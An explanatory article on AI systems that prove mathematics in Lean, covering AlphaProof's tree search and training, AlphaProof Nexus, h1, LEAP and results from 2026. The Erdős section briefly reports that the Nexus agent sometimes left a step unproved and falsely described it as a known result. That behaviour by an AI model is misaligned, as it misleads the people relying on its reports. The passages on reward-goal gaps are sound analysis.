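*MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) dropped the specialised geometry language and had language models write proofs in Lean. The model plans the argument and hands suitable parts to computer algebra software, which looks for identities like the one for the triangle above. Lean checks every step, so neither the model nor the algebra software has to be reliable. In tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an openly available model, the system proved 73 of 231 statements. It proved 29 without the outside algebra software, and 19 when the researchers also removed MechGeo's library for turning geometry into algebra.

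Changing the language model made just as much difference. On 200 of those statements, DeepSeek-V4-Pro proved 67 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved 145. Shen and colleagues did not test the stronger model without algebra software, so it is unclear how much it still depends on that software. In AlphaGeometry, the engine and the number of attempts probably contributed more to the score than the 2024 ablations suggested, but in these agents a better language model clearly leads to many more proofs.

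MechGeo has produced Lean-checked proofs of 43 past IMO problems and of the geometry problem from the 2026 olympiad. For 14 of the 43, the first attempt ended in a disproof because a language model's Lean statement of the problem was false. One statement allowed a "parallelogram" whose corners all lie on a single line, a case no human reader would consider. AlphaGeometry's engine avoids many such cases by checking a drawing, but in Lean every condition must be written down. Experts repaired the 14 statements, and the system then proved them. Such errors are hard to spot by eye. Three experts had judged 157 of the 200 statements faithful to the original problems, and MechGeo then found counterexamples to 22 of those.

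## AlphaProof: learned search for proofs checked by Lean

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, as MechGeo does, but its design comes from AlphaZero. A network proposes steps and estimates how much work remains, a tree search tries the steps, and the network learns from the proofs the search finds. Unlike AlphaGeometry's network, AlphaProof's has to write every step of the proof itself. Thomas Hubert and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the system in November 2025, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

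### Proof states and tactics

Suppose we want to prove that for every whole number $n$ there is a prime larger than $n$. Lean displays an unfinished proof as a proof state, which lists the facts available so far and the goals that remain. At the start, this state contains the number $n$ and one goal, that some prime is larger than $n$.

A tactic is a short command that changes the state by one step of reasoning. In an example from Hubert and colleagues, one tactic defines $p$ as the smallest factor of $n! + 1$ other than 1, where $n!$ is the product of all the numbers from 1 to $n$. Another tactic can then supply $p$ as the prime we want, which leaves two goals: that $p$ is prime, and that $p$ is greater than $n$. The first is true because any factor of $p$ between 1 and $p$ would also be a factor of $n! + 1$, and $p$ is the smallest such factor. The second is true because, if $p$ were $n$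 or less, it would divide both $n!$ and $n! + 1$, and therefore also 1, which is impossible.

Some tactics do very little, while others run a whole program, such as a solver for linear inequalities. Each tactic builds part of a formal object called a proof term. A small trusted part of Lean, the kernel, checks the finished term.

In AlphaProof, the proof state replaces the board position and the tactic replaces the move. The main difference is that a chess program can list every legal move, whereas nobody can list all the tactics that might work in a given proof state, because a tactic is text that can contain almost any mathematical expression.

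### Six suggestions at a time

AlphaProof's network is a transformer with 3 billion weights that reads the proof state as text. Like AlphaZero's network, it has two outputs. One proposes tactics, and the other estimates how many more tactics the proof will need.

When the search reaches a new state, AlphaProof samples six tactics from the proposer, runs them in Lean and discards any that fail. If two tactics lead to the same state, it keeps one of them, favoring shorter tactics that run faster. It samples more tactics at states the search visits often. Under the settings in the supplement to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, it samples a second batch of six after about 2,150 visits and a third after about 6,800.

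The search chooses among the sampled tactics with a version of AlphaZero's formula. One term is a score of $0.99^{k-1}$, where $k$ is the estimated number of tactics remaining, so a state eight tactics from the end scores 0.93 and one a hundred tactics from the end scores 0.37. As in AlphaZero, a second term favours tactics the search has rarely tried.

The proposer's probabilities hardly matter once a tactic is in the tree, because the formula raises them to the power 1/200. That turns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01 into 0.997 and 0.977. In AlphaZero, a very low probability can keep the search from trying a good move, whereas AlphaProof's proposer can keep the search from trying a good tactic only by failing to suggest it.

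### Goals that split

In the example about primes, a proof has to establish both that $p$ is prime and that $p$ is greater than $n$. Where there is a choice of tactics, only one has to succeed. AlphaProof's search tree therefore has a special kind of node for a goal that has split into independent parts, all of which need a proof. At such a node, the search skips the parts it has already proved and favours the one that looks hardest. This is sensible because the whole split is useless if any part can't be proved.

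Training gives a reward of −1 for each tactic, so the value of a state is minus the number of tactics still to come. When a goal splits, Hubert and colleagues count only the longest branch. If one part needs three tactics and the other needs seven, the values are

$$V_{\text{split}} = \min(-3, -7) = -7 \qquad\qquad V_{\text{before}} = -1 + (-7) = -8$$

The extra −1 is for the tactic that split the goal. Adding the branches' values would have been more natural, and would have given −10 and −11. The researchers used the longest branch because it encourages the program to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty. A split into two parts that need five tactics each has a value of −5, which is better than −7, although both proofs contain ten tactics after the split.

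### A reward for short proofs and a checker that ignores length

AlphaProof's reward differs from its explicit goal because the reward depends on the proof's length, while Lean accepts a valid proof of any length. AlphaZero's reward is the result of the game under the written rules.

The preference for short proofs had less effect than one might expect. When DeepMind released AlphaProof's first olympiad proofs, Lean users discussed them in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), a forum thread that Eric Wieser of the AlphaProof team started. Floris van Doorn, a Lean expert, called the proofs "incredibly ugly". One of them begins with an induction on the number 12, which makes no mathematical sense. The first case of the induction contains all the substantive reasoning, and the other case is trivial. Another user asked whether training shouldn't reward shorter proofs, and the 2025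 paper shows that it did.

There are several likely reasons why this wasn't enough. The reward counts tactics, however long or convoluted each one is. Extra steps don't lower the reward if they fall on a shorter branch, so the pointless induction probably added only one to the count. The search also stops at the first proof it finds. And the learning is indirect, as in AlphaZero. The proposer learns to copy the tactics in successful proofs, while the count of tactics is used only to train the evaluator, which predicts it. Short proofs are favoured mainly because the search favours states that seem close to the end.

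A user in the thread compared the odd steps to the pointless moves AlphaGo often played when it was already winning. The comparison is fair, since a proof with a wasted step is just as valid as one without. The difference between reward and goal is harmless here because the reward affects only which proofs AlphaProof tends to find, and Lean still checks each one.

### Eighty million practice problems

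AlphaZero could generate its own practice by playing, because every game of chess starts from the same position. Mathematics has no single starting position, so AlphaProof needed a large and varied supply of statements to prove, but people had written only a small number of problems in Lean.

Hubert and colleagues therefore trained a version of Gemini to translate ordinary problems into Lean. They began with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. When an expert's translation was available, they used AlphaProof to test whether Gemini's version was equivalent, and trained Gemini further on the versions that passed. The translator eventually turned about 1 million problems into 80 million formal statements. On a sample of 50 olympiad problems, its first translation was correct 60% of the time. Mistranslations did little harm in training, since AlphaProof could still try to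 prove or disprove the altered statement, but they matter a lot to someone who wants the original problem solved.

Before working on these statements, the network had learned to predict code and mathematical text, then to imitate 300,000 steps from human proofs in mathlib. In the main stage of training, AlphaProof picked a statement and chose at random whether to prove or disprove it. It favoured statements that it had solved on some attempts but not others, and stopped returning to those it had disproved. An attempt began with a budget of 250 simulations, which grew after failures to at most 16,000. This stage took about 80,000 TPU days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's chips for 20 days. The translation work that produced the practice problems took another 100,000 TPU days.

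By the end of training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of a set of past olympiad problems with only 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions of the network could not reach that level even with far more search. Much of AlphaProof's skill is therefore in its weights, as is AlphaZero's.

### Training for a single problem

If a long search fails, AlphaProof can train further on variants of the problem it is trying to solve. Gemini writes some of these, including special cases, generalisations, possible intermediate results and analogous problems. A separate program makes others by systematically changing the problem's assumptions and conclusion. Promising variants then serve as models for more, over as many as 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands.

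A copy of the network then trains on the variants and the original problem together, using the same search and Lean checks. A proof of an easier variant doesn't count as a solution, but the network can learn steps from it that may also work on the original.

Hubert and colleagues tested both methods on all 258 non-geometry problems in the olympiad's history and on 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The table gives the share AlphaProof solved. The budgets are averages per problem.

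| Method and computing time | Olympiad, all | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 56.1% |

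From the first row to the last, the score on the olympiad set rises by 25 percentage points, or roughly 65 problems, while the computing time rises 360,000-fold. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the variants themselves, because even the smaller training run used a hundred times as much computing as the longest search, and the researchers don't report a plain search with the same budget.

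DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the best earlier system the paper lists, solved 5.3% of the same Putnam problems. AlphaProof solved far more in two minutes. Its weak subject was combinatorics, where it left four in five problems unsolved even with the largest budget.

### The 2024 olympiad

DeepMind froze AlphaProof's main training before the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad were released. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. The judges had told DeepMind they cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problems, since human contestants also receive the questions in their own language. One combinatorics problem was so awkward to express in Lean that the experts had not finished translating it by the end of the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly formalised the three problems that AlphaProof went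 on to solve.

The hardest of those three, problem 6, shows what such a goal looks like. Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, gives the English version. It concerns functions $f$ on the rational numbers such that, for every $x$ and $y$, at least one of these equations holds:

$$f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y \qquad \text{or} \qquad f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)$$

Contestants had to show that, for any such function, $f(r) + f(-r)$ takes at most some fixed number $c$ of different values, and to find the smallest possible $c$.

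The answer is 2. One function that reaches it splits a number into a whole part and a fractional part, then subtracts the fractional part from the whole part. It sends 2.3 to $2 - 0.3 = 1.7$, and it sends −2.3, which is $-3 + 0.7$, to $-3 - 0.7 = -3.7$. These two outputs sum to −2, whereas the outputs for any whole number $r$ and its negative sum to 0. A full solution also has to prove that no function of this kind gives more than two values.

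The Lean version defines this kind of function and then states that 2 is the least integer $c$ such that the set of values is finite and has at most $c$ members. The word "finite" is needed because the Lean function used here to count a set's members returns 0 for an infinite set. Without that word, a function with infinitely many values would meet the condition.

The published theorem contains the answer, 2. In *AI achieves silver medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that finding this number is part of the problem. But the experts had originally left a blank for it. Gemini proposed 500 answers for each problem that needed one, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each answer. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6.

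AlphaProof proved both algebra problems and the number theory problem after two to three days of training on variants of each, but solved neither combinatorics problem. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the two systems together scored 28 points out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold of 29. AlphaProof's solutions included problem 6, which only five of the 609 contestants had solved. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of the two judges of the systems' solutions, was impressed that a program could come up with a construction so far from obvious.

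The medal comparison needs a large caveat because contestants had only nine hours, split over two sessions, for all six problems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said in Wieser's thread that the students would also have solved far more problems if they had been given three days.

### Checking before committing

KataGo detected the danger to its rings of stones only after playing the fatal move. Any game player has to make moves before knowing whether they are good, and can't take them back.

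AlphaProof keeps one search tree for its whole attempt at a problem. Its Lean environment saves earlier states, so the search can return to any of them. Hubert and colleagues compare theorem proving to a one-player game with a perfect simulator. The attempt ends when the search finds a complete proof or disproof, or when the budget runs out.

A bad estimate can slow the search. Suppose that in the example about primes the proposer suggests the smallest factor of $n + 1$ as well as the smallest factor of $n! + 1$. The $n + 1$ route fails because when $n$ is 3, the factor is 2, which is not greater than 3. But the evaluator might estimate that this route needs only five more tactics, for a score of 0.96, and that the correct route needs 30, for a score of 0.75. If those estimates never improved, the search would spend nearly all its early visits on the dead end. The formula would still give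 the correct route a few per cent of the first thousand visits and a growing share after that, so the search could eventually find the proof.

Mistakes of this kind are probably common, because AlphaProof's training discards failed attempts. The evaluator learns only from states in finished proofs and disproofs, so none of its training examples is labelled as a dead end. KataGo's evaluator had a similar gap in its training data, because self-play rarely produced rings.

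The proposer's mistakes can hurt the search more than the evaluator's. If the proposer never suggests a tactic that the proof needs, the search can't find that proof, however long it runs. AlphaProof then returns nothing, and a person learns only that it failed. A chess program, by contrast, must choose a move or lose on time.

AlphaProof's errors therefore lead to wasted time and missed proofs, but not to false theorems, provided the final check is sound. That check needs care because the search uses shortcuts that would be unacceptable in a real proof. To work on one part of a split goal, AlphaProof temporarily marks the other parts as proved. To attempt a disproof, it uses a private axiom under which a statement is true if it is false. Unrestricted use of either shortcut would make it possible to prove anything. AlphaProof therefore runs every finished proof through the standard Lean program,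 separately from the search, and confirms that it relies only on Lean's three usual axioms.

Whether Lean accepts a proof also depends on the version of the software. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), Timothy Chow reported that one of the published proofs failed when he pasted it into a current version of Lean. Another user explained that a tactic used in the proof had changed since AlphaProof wrote it. The theorem is still true, and the proof should still work in the version that AlphaProof used. The condition "Lean accepts this proof" is therefore precise only if it specifies the versions of Lean and mathlib.

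### Setting a new goal

Like AlphaGeometry's model, AlphaProof's network receives the goal as part of its input, and it trained on millions of different goals. Its evaluator estimates how many tactics are needed to prove a given statement. Lean can check a proof of any statement written in its language. A user can therefore give AlphaProof a new theorem without retraining it.

At the 2024 olympiad, each guessed answer produced a different statement, and AlphaProof worked on hundreds of them with the same weights. If someone changes the 2 in problem 6 to a 3, AlphaProof immediately has a new goal, although the statement is now false and the program should look for a disproof. AlphaZero would need retraining after a similar edit to its rule for winning.

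A readable goal doesn't guarantee that the system can reach it. AlphaProof needed days of extra training for each of its olympiad solutions, and although Lean can check combinatorics proofs as easily as algebra proofs, they are much harder for AlphaProof to find.

Some goals are also hard to state in Lean, as olympiad geometry problems were in 2024. Buzzard said that year that even the statements of the interesting conjectures in his field were well beyond Lean.

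The user has less control over the kind of proof AlphaProof returns. In a Lean theorem, the user can state what to prove, but not that the proof should be elegant or easy to follow. The preference for few tactics comes from training, so changing it would require retraining the evaluator.

### What the researchers could not do

Hubert and colleagues acknowledge several limits of AlphaProof. Most university groups could not afford to train it, and it is slow, taking several days of computing for one hard problem. It has succeeded mainly in competition mathematics, where problems use a known and fixed stock of concepts. The researchers don't know how well training on variants would work for research problems.

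Research also involves theory building, which means adding new concepts to that stock. Lean can check each step of a proof against a statement somebody has already written. It can also check that a new definition makes sense formally, but not that it is useful. The researchers call it an open question how to give AI a sense of mathematical taste, interest or beauty.

Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, trace this problem to the reward. Training can reward a correct answer or a proof that the checker accepts, but nobody knows how to write a rule that rewards deep insight. They add that a reward for novelty might favour proofs that are merely longer or stranger than usual. They also note that systems like AlphaProof learn from formal mathematics, and that translating new areas into formal language takes people a great deal of work.

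Even so, mathematicians can use such a system without sharing its taste. Kim Morrison, one of the Lean experts in Wieser's thread, said that researchers often suspect that a small intermediate statement is true and would help with a larger problem. A program that could sometimes prove such a statement would save them a lot of time, even if nobody could understand the proof. The mathematicians would still choose which statements to ask about. AlphaProof Nexus, a later DeepMind system, uses general-purpose language models for more of the work.

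## AlphaProof Nexus and the rise of general-purpose models in mathematics

AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with help from AlphaGeometry 2, but people had to translate the problems into formal language by hand, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took days of extra training. A year later, general-purpose language models scored higher while working in plain English and within the contest's time limits. If such models can do this without a specialised search program, building one may no longer be worthwhile.

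### From silver in Lean to gold in English

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42. Google DeepMind (2025) compared this score with the 28 points AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 earned the year before. The South China Morning Post reported that these were the first AI systems to cross the gold-medal threshold, and that both companies used general-purpose models that reason in natural language.

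The olympiad certified Google's result. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), OpenAI didn't enter but tested its model on the same problems. Former medallists marked OpenAI's proofs, according to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI researchers who said that the model used no tools and that they had not trained it specifically for the olympiad. Both models wrote their proofs in English, so people had to check each one.

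By the 2026 olympiad, general-purpose models could write the Lean proofs too. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) put two of them in a simple loop with Lean, and both proved all six problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $8 per problem and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro about $54. This isn't a medal result, because the models started from Lean statements that the company Axiom had written, and the researchers measured cost rather than contest time.

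### How AlphaProof Nexus works

DeepMind's own later system relies much more on a language model. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, which relies mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A user supplies a Lean file containing a theorem and the word "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The model edits the file, and Lean returns an error message if the new version doesn't compile. The process ends when no "sorry" remains and a validator has confirmed that the theorem is unchanged.

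Tsoukalas and colleagues built four versions. In the basic agent, copies of the model work independently, each in episodes of reasoning and editing. If an episode ends without a proof, the model adds a comment about what it has learned, for use in the next episode. Another version can also send missing parts of a proof to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message.

The evolutionary version lets the copies share unfinished proofs in a common pool. Lean can't determine which of two unfinished proofs is closer to completion, so a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks them by plausibility, clarity and novelty. The program turns these rankings into Elo ratings and uses a formula like AlphaZero's to choose which proof to work on next. The ratings take the place of a learned evaluator, although nobody trained Flash specifically to rank proofs. The full agent has both the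 shared pool and access to AlphaProof.

### Nine Erdős problems out of 353

Paul Erdős and his collaborators posed more than a thousand problems that mathematicians still track. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent on all 353 that had Lean statements at the time. It solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years. Each solution cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the money spent on the 344 failures.

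Problem 125 shows the level of difficulty. Set A contains the whole numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, such as 0, 1, 3, 4 and 9. Set B contains those that use only 0 and 1 in base 4, such as 0, 1, 4, 5 and 16. The question is whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to $N$, however large $N$ gets.

Counting the pairs suggests that they might. Up to $N$, A has roughly $N^{0.63}$ members and B has roughly $N^{0.5}$. That gives about $N^{1.13}$ pairs, enough to reach every number if not too many sums coincide.

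The agent proved that the answer is no. Its argument uses places where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4, such as $3^5 = 243$ and $4^4 = 256$. The largest member of A below 243 is 121, and the largest member of B below 256 is 85. Their sum is 206, and the next members are 243 and 256, so no sum falls from 207 to 242. The agent combined gaps like this at many scales to show that the share of numbers reached gets arbitrarily close to zero.

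In one run on this problem, AlphaProof proved every supporting statement except one. Gemini assessed that statement as too large and split it into parts, including one on the existence of suitable powers of 3 and 4 and another on the gaps near them. AlphaProof then proved the rest. The language model planned the argument, and AlphaProof, the older system, proved the individual statements.

The full agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). In another project, the researchers wanted a faster guaranteed rate for a known optimisation algorithm. They let the agent change the algorithm's step sizes, and it found new ones along with a proof that they worked.

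When the agent failed on an Erdős problem, its best attempts often left the whole difficulty in one unproved supporting statement that reworded the theorem. Sometimes it left a statement unproved and falsely described it as a known result. Lean accepted neither as a finished proof.

### The basic loop catches up

After the full agent had solved its nine problems, Tsoukalas and colleagues tried the other versions on them. The basic agent solved all nine. It cost two to five times as much per solution as the full agent on problems 125 and 138, but only about half as much on most of the others. Neither AlphaProof's tree search by itself nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine.

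The choice of problems favours the full agent. It had already solved all nine, so the test could not reveal any problem that only the basic agent could solve. This makes the basic agent's perfect score impressive. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the complex design because simple loops did poorly on competition problems when they were planning the work. They attribute the improvement since then partly to better language models, and they expect the full agent's remaining advantage to shrink.

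### Comparisons at similar cost

Moalla and colleagues, who worked at Meta, tested this directly. Their loop, h1, prescribes no plan or search. The model edits a Lean file, sees Lean's errors after every edit, and can look things up in Lean's library. When it submits a proof, a validator checks the proof against the original statement. If the validator rejects it, a language model summarises the progress so far and the work continues until a proof passes or the money runs out.

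In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave general-purpose models a similarly simple set of tools and ran them on the same 492 integer-sequence conjectures. The table shows the main results from both studies.

| Test | Simple loop | More structured system | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Erdős problems | h1: 82.5% of attempts, $121 per success | full Nexus: 76%, $317 per success | same |
| Erdős problem 125 | h1: none of 16 attempts | full Nexus: solved | same |
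| 672 Putnam problems | h1: 598, $1.08 per problem | Goedel-Architect: 597, $1.47 per problem | same |
| 23 theorems at doctoral exam level | h1: 9, $44 per success | MerLean: 10, $118 per success | same |
| 492 OEIS conjectures | minimal tools: 147, about $10 per success | full Nexus: 44, about $10 per success | newer in the simple loop |

The OEIS comparison is the least controlled. Claude Opus 4.8, which produced the 147 results, came out about three months after the Gemini model in Nexus. DeepMind's researchers also checked that all 44 of their results matched the intended conjectures. Adamczewski did not repeat that check for the 147, and a mistranslated conjecture is often easier to settle. Still, the gap is large, and neither a more elaborate agent design nor access to 476,000 mathematics papers raised the scores in Adamczewski's tests.

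The Erdős comparison is fairer because both systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the averages leave out problem 125, where every h1 attempt ended with Lean running out of time. Structured search therefore still does better on at least one hard problem. But h1 overtook MerLean on the exam-level theorems, with 13 successes, when the researchers switched to the next Claude model.

Moalla and colleagues also compared other models with AlphaProof on 100 research conjectures with known solutions. AlphaProof had proved 50. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model, matched that score in h1 for an estimated 30 cents or less per problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol proved 78. A slightly newer DeepSeek model, with no training specifically for the task, proved 670 of 672 Putnam problems in the Lean service that *Eureka* (2026) describes. AlphaProof had solved 56% of a smaller set of Putnam problems after 500 TPU days of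 extra training per problem.

A simple loop can still perform badly. With the same Gemini 3 Flash model and a $20 limit, h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems, while an earlier simple loop, AxProverBase, solved 18. AxProverBase made the model rewrite its whole proof after each round of feedback, whereas h1 allowed small edits. When Moalla and colleagues removed h1's tools for looking up results and testing fragments of proof, its score fell from 69 to 49. So the connection to Lean matters a great deal, even if a prescribed search often doesn't.

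### What structure still adds in LEAP

*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Google and UCLA, is some of the best evidence for keeping an explicit search. It used Gemini 3.1 Pro without any specialised prover. If the model can't prove a theorem directly, it proposes a plan of smaller statements, called lemmas. Lean checks that the theorem would follow from the lemmas, and the program then tries to prove each lemma in the same way. Only one plan has to succeed, but every lemma in it needs a proof. AlphaProof similarly has to prove every part of a split goal, but it searches over single tactics rather than plans.

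Lean can check whether a plan is valid, but not whether it helps. In one failed run, LEAP expanded the definitions in a goal, then folded them back, which gave the original goal as its new lemma. It repeated this until its budget ran out. LEAP normally prevents such loops by having a language model review whether the lemmas are easier than the theorem. Without the reviewer, it failed eight times on a hard Putnam problem that it had solved within two attempts with the reviewer.

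LEAP also stores lemmas in a shared graph, so a proof found for one plan is available to the others. Kung and colleagues compared this with a tree in which lemmas weren't shared. LEAP solved 25 of 30 easier olympiad-style problems with the graph and 22 with the tree. On 30 harder problems, it solved 17 with the graph and 12 with the tree. The model and workflow were the same, so sharing lemmas probably accounts for the difference.

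LEAP proved all nine of the Erdős problems that Nexus had solved, so those problems didn't require a specialised prover. It also solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, but so did h1 with the same Gemini model, for about $7 per problem. Moalla and colleagues leave LEAP out of their main comparisons, so it isn't clear whether h1 could match LEAP on the harder olympiad-style set.

Provers with specially trained components have had mixed results. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad problems. In the tests by Kung and colleagues, it solved nine of the 12 Putnam problems and 20% of the harder olympiad-style set, compared with 57% of that set for LEAP. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports 11 of the 12 Putnam problems for Seed-Prover 1.5, whose developers trained the model itself to use Lean as a tool.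 These systems ran with different models and amounts of computing, so the scores don't isolate the effect of specialised training.

### Why tree search failed for DeepSeek's reasoning model

In its January 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek explained why it had abandoned tree search. Its researchers had tried to copy AlphaZero's training method. They split answers into steps, used Monte Carlo tree search with a learned evaluator to find good answers, and trained both the model and the evaluator on the results.

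DeepSeek ran into two problems. First, the number of possible continuations grows much faster in text than in chess. With 35 legal moves per position, chess has about 43,000 three-move sequences, while a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows $10^{15}$ sequences of three word pieces. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could try at each point, but the model then tended to get stuck on answers that were better only than similar answers. Second, the search depended on the evaluator, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one that judged partial answers well.

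DeepSeek found that search could improve answers with an already trained evaluator, but it couldn't reproduce AlphaZero's cycle of improvement. This is one company's experience with ordinary text. AlphaProof did make the cycle work, but in Lean, where a program can check each step.

### A rule that shapes the weights and then disappears

DeepSeek switched to a simpler method, training on automatically checkable answers. For a maths question with a known answer, a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one. For a coding problem, it runs tests. The model makes several attempts at each question, and training compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the average for the group:

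$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Suppose two of the model's ten attempts are correct. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each correct attempt gets $A = 2$ and each wrong one $A = -0.5$. Training then makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all ten attempts are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

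In DeepSeek's first experiment of this kind, the model's score on a demanding American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It learned to write longer chains of reasoning in which it checked its work and changed its approach, although nobody had programmed a search procedure.

People wrote the rule that determines whether an answer is correct, and they can change it before the next training run. But the rule stays in the training code, so changing it after training doesn't affect the finished model's weights or its answers to new questions.

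A high reward also doesn't show what the model learned to aim for. A model that reasons correctly gets the same reward as one that reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out, just as an agent in the maze with red doors got the same reward whether it had learned to reach a door or to reach something red. In AlphaProof, by contrast, Lean checks every step, both in training and when the system attempts a new theorem.

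A loop like h1 restores part of this arrangement by attaching a checker to a model that has none built in. Moalla and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 100 advanced algebra problems. It solved 63 in Claude Code, where it could stop at any time, and 73 when it had h1's Lean tools and instructions but could still stop. In h1 itself it solved 83, because the loop made it continue after a rejected proof. The written goal is a condition for stopping, and the model's weights still determine how it looks for a proof.

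### Who found the results of 2026, and when Lean came in

A Lean certificate shows that a theorem follows from Lean's axioms, but not how the proof was found. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *From Solvers to Research* that a claim about AI's contribution needs separate evidence about how the proof came about. The table gives such evidence for some of the best-known results, mostly from Liu's chronology.

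| Result | Who or what found the argument | Formal checking |
|---|---|---|
| Nine Erdős problems, May | Gemini 3.1 Pro and AlphaProof | Lean guided the search throughout |
| Disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, May | internal OpenAI model | nine mathematicians verified it |
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, July | Levent Alpöge with Claude Fable 5 | Isabelle, another proof assistant, within a day |
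| Ten open problems, August | OpenAI's Astra | Lean certificates for all ten |
| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, September | people, decades earlier | Claude put the known proof into Lean |
| Navier–Stokes equations with a force term, September | a large group of OpenAI agents | Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Alpöge with Claude | released as a Lean proof |
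| Invariant subspace problem, December | internal Claude model | Lean proof released with a paper |

Fermat's Last Theorem is the clearest case of a proof being formally checked after it was written. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to formalise it. New results can also be proved first and formalised later. DeepMind's research agent Aletheia solved Erdős problem 1051 in natural language, and the system in *LeanMarathon* (2026) later turned the published argument into about 8,500 lines of Lean.

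The work on the Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify. Alpöge had found an approach that worked in a simpler setting and guided Claude towards a similar one for the primes. Claude then supplied much of the technical argument, including how many times to repeat the central construction. This part of the work was about mathematical ideas, and the two formalised the result afterwards. It isn't clear how much Lean's error messages helped them fill in details. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta* report that contrasts these months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

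Lean mattered more here than it usually does when a proof is checked after the fact, because the Lean proof was the only complete one that people could realistically use. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean library has about 17 million lines, and within a day other people had compiled it and run several independent checkers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also confirms that the theorem is exactly the statement in Lean's standard library. People have been slower to understand the proof, and Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), still assumes 13 of the statements it needs.

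The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space preserves a closed subspace other than the zero subspace and the whole space. Claude found an operator that does not. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) confirms that the proof passes three independent checkers. Anthropic's researchers also read the argument and improved its presentation. The proof is under 4,000 lines of Lean, so people can follow it far more easily than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The release shows that Lean checked the finished argument, but not whether the model used Lean while looking for it.

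Lean clearly guided discovery in the Nexus results, the OEIS experiments and eight open problems that h1 settled. Most of these questions are much less famous than the Riemann hypothesis, and many of the OEIS conjectures had probably received little attention. The best-known results seem to have come more from informal reasoning, with formal proof used afterwards to make certain they were correct.

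### Checkers without a prescribed search

One reading of this record is that explicit checkers remain essential. Kung and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 128 independent attempts at each of their easier problems, and it solved 20%. With a single attempt and up to 20 rounds of corrections from Lean, it solved 36.6%. Checking also matters when a machine produces mathematics faster than people can read it. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, about half of them unverified. Within days it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 more. (Models that judge proofs written in English can catch some such mistakes, but they make mistakes of their own.)

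The other reading is that explicit search has lost much of its advantage. Tree search made AlphaProof possible in 2024, but AlphaProof alone could not solve any of the nine Erdős problems that the basic loop solved in 2026. Aarhus University, where one of the Nexus researchers works, describes the strongest current systems as agents built around general-purpose models. Problem 125 and LEAP's shared lemmas are reasons not to dismiss structured search entirely, although in both cases a general-purpose model wrote the plans that the structure organised.

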